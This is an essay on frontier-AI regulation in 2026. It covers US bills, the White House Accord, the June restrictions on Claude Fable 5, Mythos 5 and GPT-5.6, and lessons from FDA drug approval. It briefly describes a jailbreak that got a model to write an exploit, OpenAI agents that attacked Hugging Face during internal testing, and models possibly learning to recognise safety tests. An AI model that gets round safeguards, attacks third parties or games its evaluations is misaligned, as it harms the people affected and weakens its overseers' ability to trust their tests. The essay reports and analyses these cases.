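The text seems to support the companies on the tests themselves and the Commission on the companies' wider procedures for managing risk. If a court accepted the lawyers' full argument, the EU could recall a model from sale but could not punish the kind of failure that led to the July attack. SB 53 may not have covered that attack either. Legislators in Europe and the United States wrote their rules mainly for released models.

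### The White House Accord

The US government has also obtained voluntary commitments from developers without a statute. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the background.

The White House has since set dates for them. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards the auditors are to apply.

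Like the Seoul commitments, the Accord has a deadline but no legal penalty. Its forum is more powerful, though, because the White House can summon chief executives and embarrass them, and a company that hopes for government contracts has reason to please the White House. The government can also question an auditor instead of relying only on the company. But this president or the next could drop the Accord.

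### Three proposals in Congress

Federal proposals have become much stricter during 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years and offered a voluntary federal testing programme. By September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would have given developers a duty of care and created a federal power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that the Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

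That month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They argued that transparency would continue to fall short without binding federal standards, and that the government should write those standards instead of the companies. SB 53 does not meet this demand. The organisations also asked Congress to let states go further than the federal standards.

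Three proposals had been made by 4 December, and none of them is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and that none would override stronger state laws. Only the MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would let officials block a model, but a company would not need their permission to release one.

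The FRONTIER Act requires the least. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version in July to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, has since revised it. Her version sets no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to block a model would have no fixed standard to cite, and the company would find it harder to predict what might lead to a refusal.

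The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, includes standards set by the government. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In practice this might come close to requiring approval, since officials would see each model beforehand and could object in time. But a model could still go on sale if they were too busy to object.

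Two other parts of the SAFE AI Act address dangers that the state laws hardly cover. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might help a company in Hugging Face's position. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to come into effect. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face the main requirements until the summer of 2028.

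Any bill that has not passed by 3 January will lapse with the present Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change the developer's position most, because a model would stay off the market if officials did nothing. Independent organisations, not government staff, would test the models, so the quality of each approval would depend heavily on who chose and paid the testers. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does, since the government held back three models in June 2026 without a licensing law.

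## How the US government held back three models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government kept three frontier models from most of their intended users, although Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models. Officials issued an export control directive covering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but only asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. All the restrictions had ended by 9 July.

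### The spring request about Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April. Some weeks later, the White House asked the company not to widen access. According to *Government control of AI has begun*, the AI newsletter Transformer's account of a Wall Street Journal report, officials seem to have worried that the model's hacking abilities might reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The second worry concerns the government's own access as a customer rather than its role as a regulator.

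The White House had no specific legal power to block a model, and no threshold for deciding when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but its relations with the administration were already poor. The company had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February, initially over limits on the military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

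### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use this process to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the government would help the developer choose.

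Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but they can still use their existing powers, which another clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that because the threshold is classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it, and the public will not be able to comment on it. It also warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined.

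### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June, long before the voluntary framework was ready. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

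The Commerce Department's export control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those living in the United States. The directive required Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, even those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a later lawsuit over government records, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and nobody had ever used this export authority to control access to an AI model.

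Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Officials had told the company only verbally about a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

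The report behind the directive came from researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic later repeated the exercise with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

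Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official gave Axios a different reason for the ban, saying the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. The official also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The two reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but it could do little to speed up the government's work on its own systems. The letter gave no reasons, so Anthropic could not tell from it which problem it had to solve.

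### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic worked with officials and Amazon for the next two weeks. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and reported that this blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the center agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for the ban is harder to see, though safeguards that are strong overall could still have a worrying gap.

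On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other partners in the US and abroad, so the government kept some informal control after the legal controls ended.

Anthropic announced four commitments on the day the controls ended:

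- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's own staff helping the evaluators
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic had already been doing some of this with the government for nearly two years. The company did not say whether officials had made any of it a condition of lifting the ban.

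### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. However, the official's remark about a failed attempt to pause Anthropic's release suggests there may have been an earlier request. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and it wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

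OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July.

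Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But according to the earlier Axios report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

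| Model | How officials restricted it | Began | Ended | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Export control directive | 12 June | Controls lifted 30 June; back on sale 1 July | A new classifier and further CAISI tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same directive | 12 June | Some US organisations from 26 June; controls lifted 30 June | Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government |
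| GPT-5.6 | A request | 26 June | 9 July | CAISI tests and meetings with officials |

### The unpublished review framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. The White House confirmed this two days later but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use for testing, or when companies would begin using it, as Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. An official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies. They largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

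On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security, but they wanted the framework's standards, requirements and procedures made public. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that members of Congress needed to read it while writing their own rules.

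Protect Democracy had already sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The government produced 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, which included the framework's text, its legal basis and the identity of the trusted partners.

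On 30 October the government refused that too. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The framework was still unpublished in early November, three months after the agencies had finished it.

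The government cited three exemptions for the seven pages, and two are surprising. One covers classified information, although an official had called the framework unclassified in August. Another protects privileged discussions within the government, although officials had shown the framework to companies. The government could answer that some passages are classified or that the companies saw a different version, but outsiders can't check either answer without the text.

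California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain any material change. The federal government has not accepted a similar duty for the framework it uses to review their models.

### What the restrictions secured

The government used the power to block before it asked for explanations. The directive was a stop order, since Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days. On the evening of 12 June it was also pure control in Bovens's sense, because Anthropic had to obey before anyone had heard its side. The following weeks were closer to accountability, because Anthropic presented its evidence, officials tested the safeguards, and the government gave a verdict.

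The clearest gain was the new classifier, but its value depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. If weaker, publicly available models could do the same work, as Anthropic reported, an attacker blocked by Fable 5 could use one of them instead. The government also gained eighteen days to strengthen its systems, though officials have not said how they used that time.

Officials also had a better reason to act than the Amazon findings alone suggest. Fable 5's safeguards were the only barrier between the public and a model that Anthropic itself would not release without them. Researchers got past them within days, and officials could not yet know whether the same method would unlock something worse. Imposing a ban before testing makes sense when the possible harm is large and hard to reverse. That argument justifies a ban for the days it takes to run the tests. It is a weaker defence of a ban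 lasting eighteen days, and it doesn't explain why the letter gave no reasons.

The government probably gained most in its dealings with the companies. Anthropic had promised it earlier access, and OpenAI had experts in Washington ready to answer questions. Both companies had much the same incentive to share information as they would have had if a formal rule had required them to apply for approval.

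None of this applied to models in internal testing, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Protect Democracy has since complained that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the secret framework tests for that kind of failure.

### What they cost

Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was unavailable for more than two weeks. The Commerce Department's stop order barred only foreigners, so a company able to check nationality could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider building such checks. Transformer argues that officials knew a total shutdown was the only way for Anthropic to comply, and that they wanted one.

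The directive also cut off the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. For two weeks, this held back some of the defensive work that officials said the country needed.

The new classifier has caused a smaller but longer-lasting problem. Anthropic admits that the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. This interrupts some users' work to protect against a technique that, by Anthropic's account, posed little danger.

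The effect on investment and competition is harder to measure. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the interventions "hugely bearish" for investors, and Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". Pincus supports clear regulation, so he was objecting to unpredictability rather than government involvement.

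### What a company could contest

Anthropic had few legal ways to challenge the directive. The executive order creates no enforceable rights against the government, and the directive did not rest on it. The Commerce Department's usual authority for export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. A company could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and Anthropic's models were back on sale within three weeks.

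OpenAI had even less to challenge, because nobody had ordered it to do anything. If it had sued, the government could have replied that the company had limited the release voluntarily. An informal request therefore protects officials from review better than a formal veto does.

Anthropic could at least dispute the technical evidence. It obtained the Amazon report, reran the tests and published the results. But the government has not published a reply, so outsiders can't tell whether the comparison with weaker models, the new classifier or progress on the government's own systems led it to lift the ban.

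Nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act, which was part of the difficulty. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low for added ability. A company could base its arguments to the government on a published scale, although the companies drafting this one are those the government would be judging.

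### The charge of de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress makes this charge most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. It worries less about officials' power to restrict models than about who controls that power and how secretly they can use it. A president could, for example, give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a model while a favoured competitor launches its own. Transformer similarly found it hard to tell whether the directive reflected a concern for safety or an attempt to hurt a company the administration dislikes.

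The order of events partly supports the charge. Anthropic reportedly refused to pause its release, and the directive followed. Two weeks later OpenAI received a request and complied. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on its release since before the directive, so it might have agreed anyway. The White House can also point out that no law stops a company from launching without a review, though a company that did so would risk the Commerce Department using the same export authority again.

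The arrangement is more like approval of each model than a licence, but it has no published standard or fixed deadline, and companies cannot easily appeal.

Anthropic objected to the procedure. On the day of the directive, it repeated its support for a government power to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress takes a similar position. It accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict models and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. The bills now before Congress would write a blocking power into law.

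David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to the restrictions themselves. He wrote that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", because American companies would face delays that Chinese ones do not. Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity. If that is right, holding back an American model does little to keep such abilities from attackers. Anthropic, however, describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If so, restricting it would do more to keep those abilities from attackers. The NSA's benchmarks might help settle this, but they are classified.

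The administration itself has expressed views much like Sacks's. Sean Cairncross heads the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that on 1 October he warned against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with the industry. Four weeks later his office sent Protect Democracy the letter refusing to release the framework.

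## What wrong refusals and wrong approvals cost: evidence from medicines

Outsiders can't tell whether the June restrictions prevented any harm, and even if they could, three models over a few weeks would be too few to judge a veto by. Medicines offer far more evidence. Since 1938, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the safety of new drugs before they go on sale, and economists and doctors have argued for half a century about whether it is too strict. Some have tried to measure how much patients lose when a good drug is delayed, and others how much they suffer when a bad one is approved.

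### Why an agency may lean towards refusal

If an agency approves a drug that kills a thousand people, doctors and reporters can find at least some of the victims, and legislators can ask the responsible official to explain. If the agency delays a drug that would have saved a thousand people, they die of the disease they already had, and few of their relatives will learn that a treatment was waiting for approval. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to delay even when approval would save more lives. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a libertarian foundation, places the victims of delay in an "invisible graveyard".

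The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960. Almost all of them were in Europe, because the FDA had not approved the drug. Congress responded in 1962 by tightening the FDA's rules. Wardell and Lasagna (1975), in *Regulation and Drug Development*, point out that the new rules would not have prevented such a disaster.

Nobody reacted this way to deaths that Wardell and Lasagna attribute to delayed approval. For five years, a safer type of sleeping pill was approved in Britain but not in the United States. They estimate that sedatives and sleeping pills caused at least 3,700 accidental deaths in the United States over a five-year period. Judging by how many doctors in New Zealand had switched to the safer type, they thought that earlier approval, with official encouragement, could have prevented about a third of these deaths. The estimate is rough, since American doctors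 might have switched more slowly. But Wardell and Lasagna note that a new drug that killed anywhere near that many people would have been considered a major disaster.

Regulators also face pressure to approve. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, told Harvard Magazine in *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches. Organised patients can draw attention to the people harmed by delay.

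An AI agency would also hear from companies that can afford to sue over a refusal. The public might complain less, because people are unlikely to miss a model that never launched. They noticed the June shutdown of Fable 5 because they had been using it. This makes it hard to predict whether such an agency would be strict or lenient, and it might become lenient during years without accidents and very strict after one.

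### The drug lag

Before 1962, an American company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the FDA had not rejected it within sixty days. This automatic approval resembled the waiting period for large mergers. The 1962 amendments abolished it, required evidence that the drug worked, and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs the amendments had kept off the American market. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a compound that nobody had marketed before. An average of 42 a year appeared in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from before the amendments to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier demand, such as the number of prescriptions. From this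 model, he estimated that far more drugs would have appeared after 1962 under the old rules than actually did, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

The FDA's defenders replied that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Peltzman checked ratings by three groups of experts and found that fewer than 10% of new drugs had been ineffective, both before and after 1962. As an example of the harm from delaying important drugs, he estimated that about 13,000 more Americans would have died if the first effective tuberculosis drugs had arrived two years later.

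Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman's method counts the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the amendments. Thalidomide had made doctors and drug companies more cautious. Safety tests had become more elaborate and expensive, and companies might have run them without any law. Researchers may also have already made the easiest discoveries.

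Comparing the United States with Britain helps with this problem, because all of those changes affected Britain too. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but required no formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs that reached each market between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Drugs available in both countries had usually reached Britain first. The United States was the fifty-first country to get rifampin, an important tuberculosis drug.

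But a count of drugs does not measure health, because some of the drugs missing in America had close substitutes there, and Wardell accepted that Britain had suffered more harm from new drugs. He and Lasagna still concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained, although they had little data on how much good the extra drugs did. Starting the comparison in 1962 also favours Britain. Thalidomide had left the British market by the end of 1961, so the comparison omits the FDA's greatest success.

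The gap later narrowed. By 1974 Britain had lost its lead in antibacterial drugs, though not in drugs for the heart or the stomach. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, counted 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 available only in the United States. Britain was still 2.9 years ahead on cancer drugs.

Grabowski and his colleagues combined the two approaches. For each country they calculated how many new drugs that companies discovered and introduced per dollar of research, and they used Britain as a comparison to estimate what would have happened in America without the amendments. The table sets each country's result for 1966–70 at 100.

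| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Research became much less productive in both countries, so the amendments cannot explain the whole American decline. But American productivity fell about sixfold during the 1960s, compared with threefold in Britain. In the early 1970s, when Britain tightened its own rules, British productivity fell faster. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the amendments raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise.

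This is better evidence than Peltzman's, though it rests on only two years of British data from before 1962. It could also understate the effect of the amendments, because British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules. A veto can reduce the number of good products even if the regulator refuses few of them, because companies give up on projects that have become too expensive. An AI agency's record of refusals would not include those abandoned projects.

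### Faster reviews and dangerous drugs

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The fees paid for more staff, and the agency promised to decide on most applications within a set time, usually six to ten months. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimate in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that the faster decisions were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies together. They also estimate that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000 years of life, even if they blamed the faster reviews for every drug later withdrawn as unsafe and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody.

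That limit may be much too low because of a single drug, the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004 after evidence that it caused heart attacks. Philipson and his colleagues estimated that it caused 1,349 deaths, but they relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had reported to the FDA, and such reports miss most cases. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues (2005) compared the medical records of patients on Vioxx with those of patients on similar drugs, and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these people died and each lost about 16 years of life, the loss from Vioxx alone was some 630,000 to 1 million years, which is several times the supposed limit and far more than the gains.

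An FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and a slower review might not have kept Vioxx off the market. But if the true toll was even half of Graham's estimate, this one mistaken approval did more harm than years of faster reviews did good, so an agency can do badly overall even if it rarely makes mistakes.

Deadlines may cause mistakes. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that companies later had to withdraw drugs, or add severe warnings to them, more often if the FDA had approved the drugs in the last two months before a deadline than if it had approved them at other times. Rushed reviews may explain this. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so are more likely to be undecided when the deadline approaches.

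Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used more data and again found that decisions piled up before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, dispute their analysis of safety. The disagreement is hard to settle because companies withdraw so few drugs (nine between 1998 and 2005) that a handful of cases can change the result. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that Congress should pay for more reviewers and judge the FDA by the quality of its decisions as well as their speed.

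Faster approval sometimes does a great deal of good. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study of more recent drug policy, credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with "unprecedented net benefits". Each month of delay did great harm during the pandemic, so the FDA had good reason to accept less evidence than usual about long-term effects.

### How strict the test should be

A clinical trial can make a useless drug look effective or an effective drug look useless. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. A stricter standard would approve fewer useless drugs but reject more effective ones. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses data on how much harm each disease does in the United States to calculate the standard that would minimise the total expected harm from both errors.

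The best standard depends heavily on the disease. For pancreatic cancer, which usually kills quickly, an earlier version of the paper put it at 27.9%, more than ten times the usual figure. A patient with a few months to live has little to lose from trying a drug that fails and could gain a great deal from one that works. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the usual standard was too lenient. So the FDA may be too cautious about some drugs and not cautious enough about others.

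The same reasoning gives a rule for AI models. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would do if it is, and B the benefit lost by refusing or delaying a safe one. If the agency approves the model, the expected loss is p × H. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − p) × B, because it loses the benefit only if the model was safe. The agency should approve when the loss from approving is smaller, which is when

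p < B / (B + H).

If B is $50 billion and H is $5 trillion, the threshold is about 1%, so the agency should refuse a model with a 2% chance of being unsafe. If H is only $500 billion, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the agency should approve the same model.

The agency has to estimate p from an imperfect test. Suppose it uses the test from the earlier example, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, but now only 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous instead of 10 of 100.

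| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| Passed and approved | 2 | 891 | 0.2% |

The agency is right to follow the test, even though more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes, because a flagged model has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, well above the 1% threshold. The chance for a model that passes is well below the threshold. The 99 wrong refusals cost about $5 trillion and the two wrong approvals cost $10 trillion, for a total of about $15 trillion. Approving every model would cost $50 trillion, and refusing every model almost as much.

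A high share of wrong refusals therefore does not show that an agency is too strict. But the agency might find its policy very hard to defend, because the companies behind the 99 safe models would all have a legitimate complaint, and nobody could point to the eight disasters that had not happened.

A different estimate of the harm would change how the agency should use the same test. If a dangerous model would do less than about $620 billion of harm, the agency should approve even the models that the test flags. If it would do more than about $22 trillion, the agency should refuse even the models that pass, until it has a better test. Two people who agree about how good the test is can therefore disagree about whether to have a veto, because one of them expects a much larger catastrophe.

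These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, and no agency will review a thousand of them soon. The rule also treats every loss as a sum of money, which is harder to justify when the harm includes very many deaths.

### Where AI differs from medicine

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell consider FDA-style approval regulation for AI, in which a company must run certain experiments and needs a licence that depends on the results. They argue that a simple version would suit frontier AI badly because it is hard to define the product that needs approval, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms. The risks can also spread beyond the original user, and many different parties build, adapt and run a model. They do not reject the idea, since better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules might overcome some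 of these problems.

The risk to other people is a reason to make a veto over frontier AI stricter than the one over medicines. A patient who takes a new drug usually bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, which is why Wardell and Lasagna wanted doctors to make such choices for individual patients. The victims of a biological weapon made with a model's help would not have agreed to the risk. Rocket launches and dangerous biological experiments are closer comparisons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites both in proposing that companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually have to get approval.

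The lack of an accepted trial is a reason to doubt that a veto would work. A drug company tests one product on patients with one disease and measures an outcome chosen beforehand. Even then, a small effect is hard to detect. Wardell and Lasagna describe a study of two forms of a painkiller in 100 patients that had less than a 10% chance of detecting a real difference of 20%. Raising the chance to 95% would have required 4,500 patients and, at the study's pace, fifty-two years.

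A frontier model has thousands of uses, and the worst outcome may be one that nobody has observed. The trial with novices in the invented case measures how much a model helps with one simulated task, but an agency would still have to guess how likely anyone is to use that help in an attack. If the agency can't say whether p is 0.1% or 10%, a threshold of 1% gives it little guidance, and in practice the decision would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

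Recent supporters of approval have not solved this. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants an FDA-style system for AI. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that satisfying the FDA costs about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least such a requirement. Frontier developers could afford that, but they would still need to know which experiments to run. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval scheme could be more flexible than older ones, but the scheme would have developers argue for a model's safety before building it, when there is no model to test.

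Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises the same difficulty about a milder idea, that companies should evaluate their internal models before using them to develop new ones. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Lorica is sceptical of new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely, but people who fear one also need answers to these questions.

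An AI agency's errors could also be more closely linked than the FDA's. A flaw in a trial of a heart drug is little reason to doubt a trial of an antibiotic. But AI companies use similar training methods, and an agency would probably give their models similar tests. In the worked example, the test misses two dangerous models out of ten on average. It could have that average if it caught all ten four times out of five and missed all ten otherwise, for instance because the models had all learned to recognise it. This could be worse than missing two every time, because a society that could recover from two disasters might not recover from ten.

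The FDA can correct some of its mistakes, because harm from a bad drug builds up patient by patient and a withdrawal protects everyone who has not yet taken it. A dangerous AI model might do most of its harm at once, and no agency can recall published weights. As with the June ban, this difference can justify waiting for further tests, even when the rule narrowly favours approval. Waiting six months without further tests would deprive users of six months of benefit and leave p unchanged.

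Delay also causes a different problem for AI, because models are replaced quickly. After 1967, the FDA's average review time reached 27 months, and a frontier model that waited that long would probably be obsolete. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that developers update models almost weekly, so officials might approve one version while customers use another. It suggests regulating the company instead of the model. An agency could also approve a range of changes in advance and review a model again only when its abilities grew substantially.

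A brief delay to a short-lived model costs fairly little, though, because people can keep using the previous model and lose only the improvement. If the $50 billion benefit builds up evenly over a year, a one-month delay costs about $4 billion. If a month of testing would reliably reveal the danger, and the harm would still cost $5 trillion, the delay is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.08%. This supports a quick review by a well-staffed agency, but not reviews like those of the late 1960s.

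Of the differences between medicines and AI, foreign competition most weakens the case for a veto. When the FDA kept a dangerous drug off the American market, Americans were largely safe from it even if it harmed patients in Britain, but an AI model released abroad can help someone attack the United States. A refusal also gives foreign companies time to catch up, which was Sacks's objection to the June restrictions. *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, then leaving his post as a White House AI adviser, made a similar argument against an FDA-style regulator.

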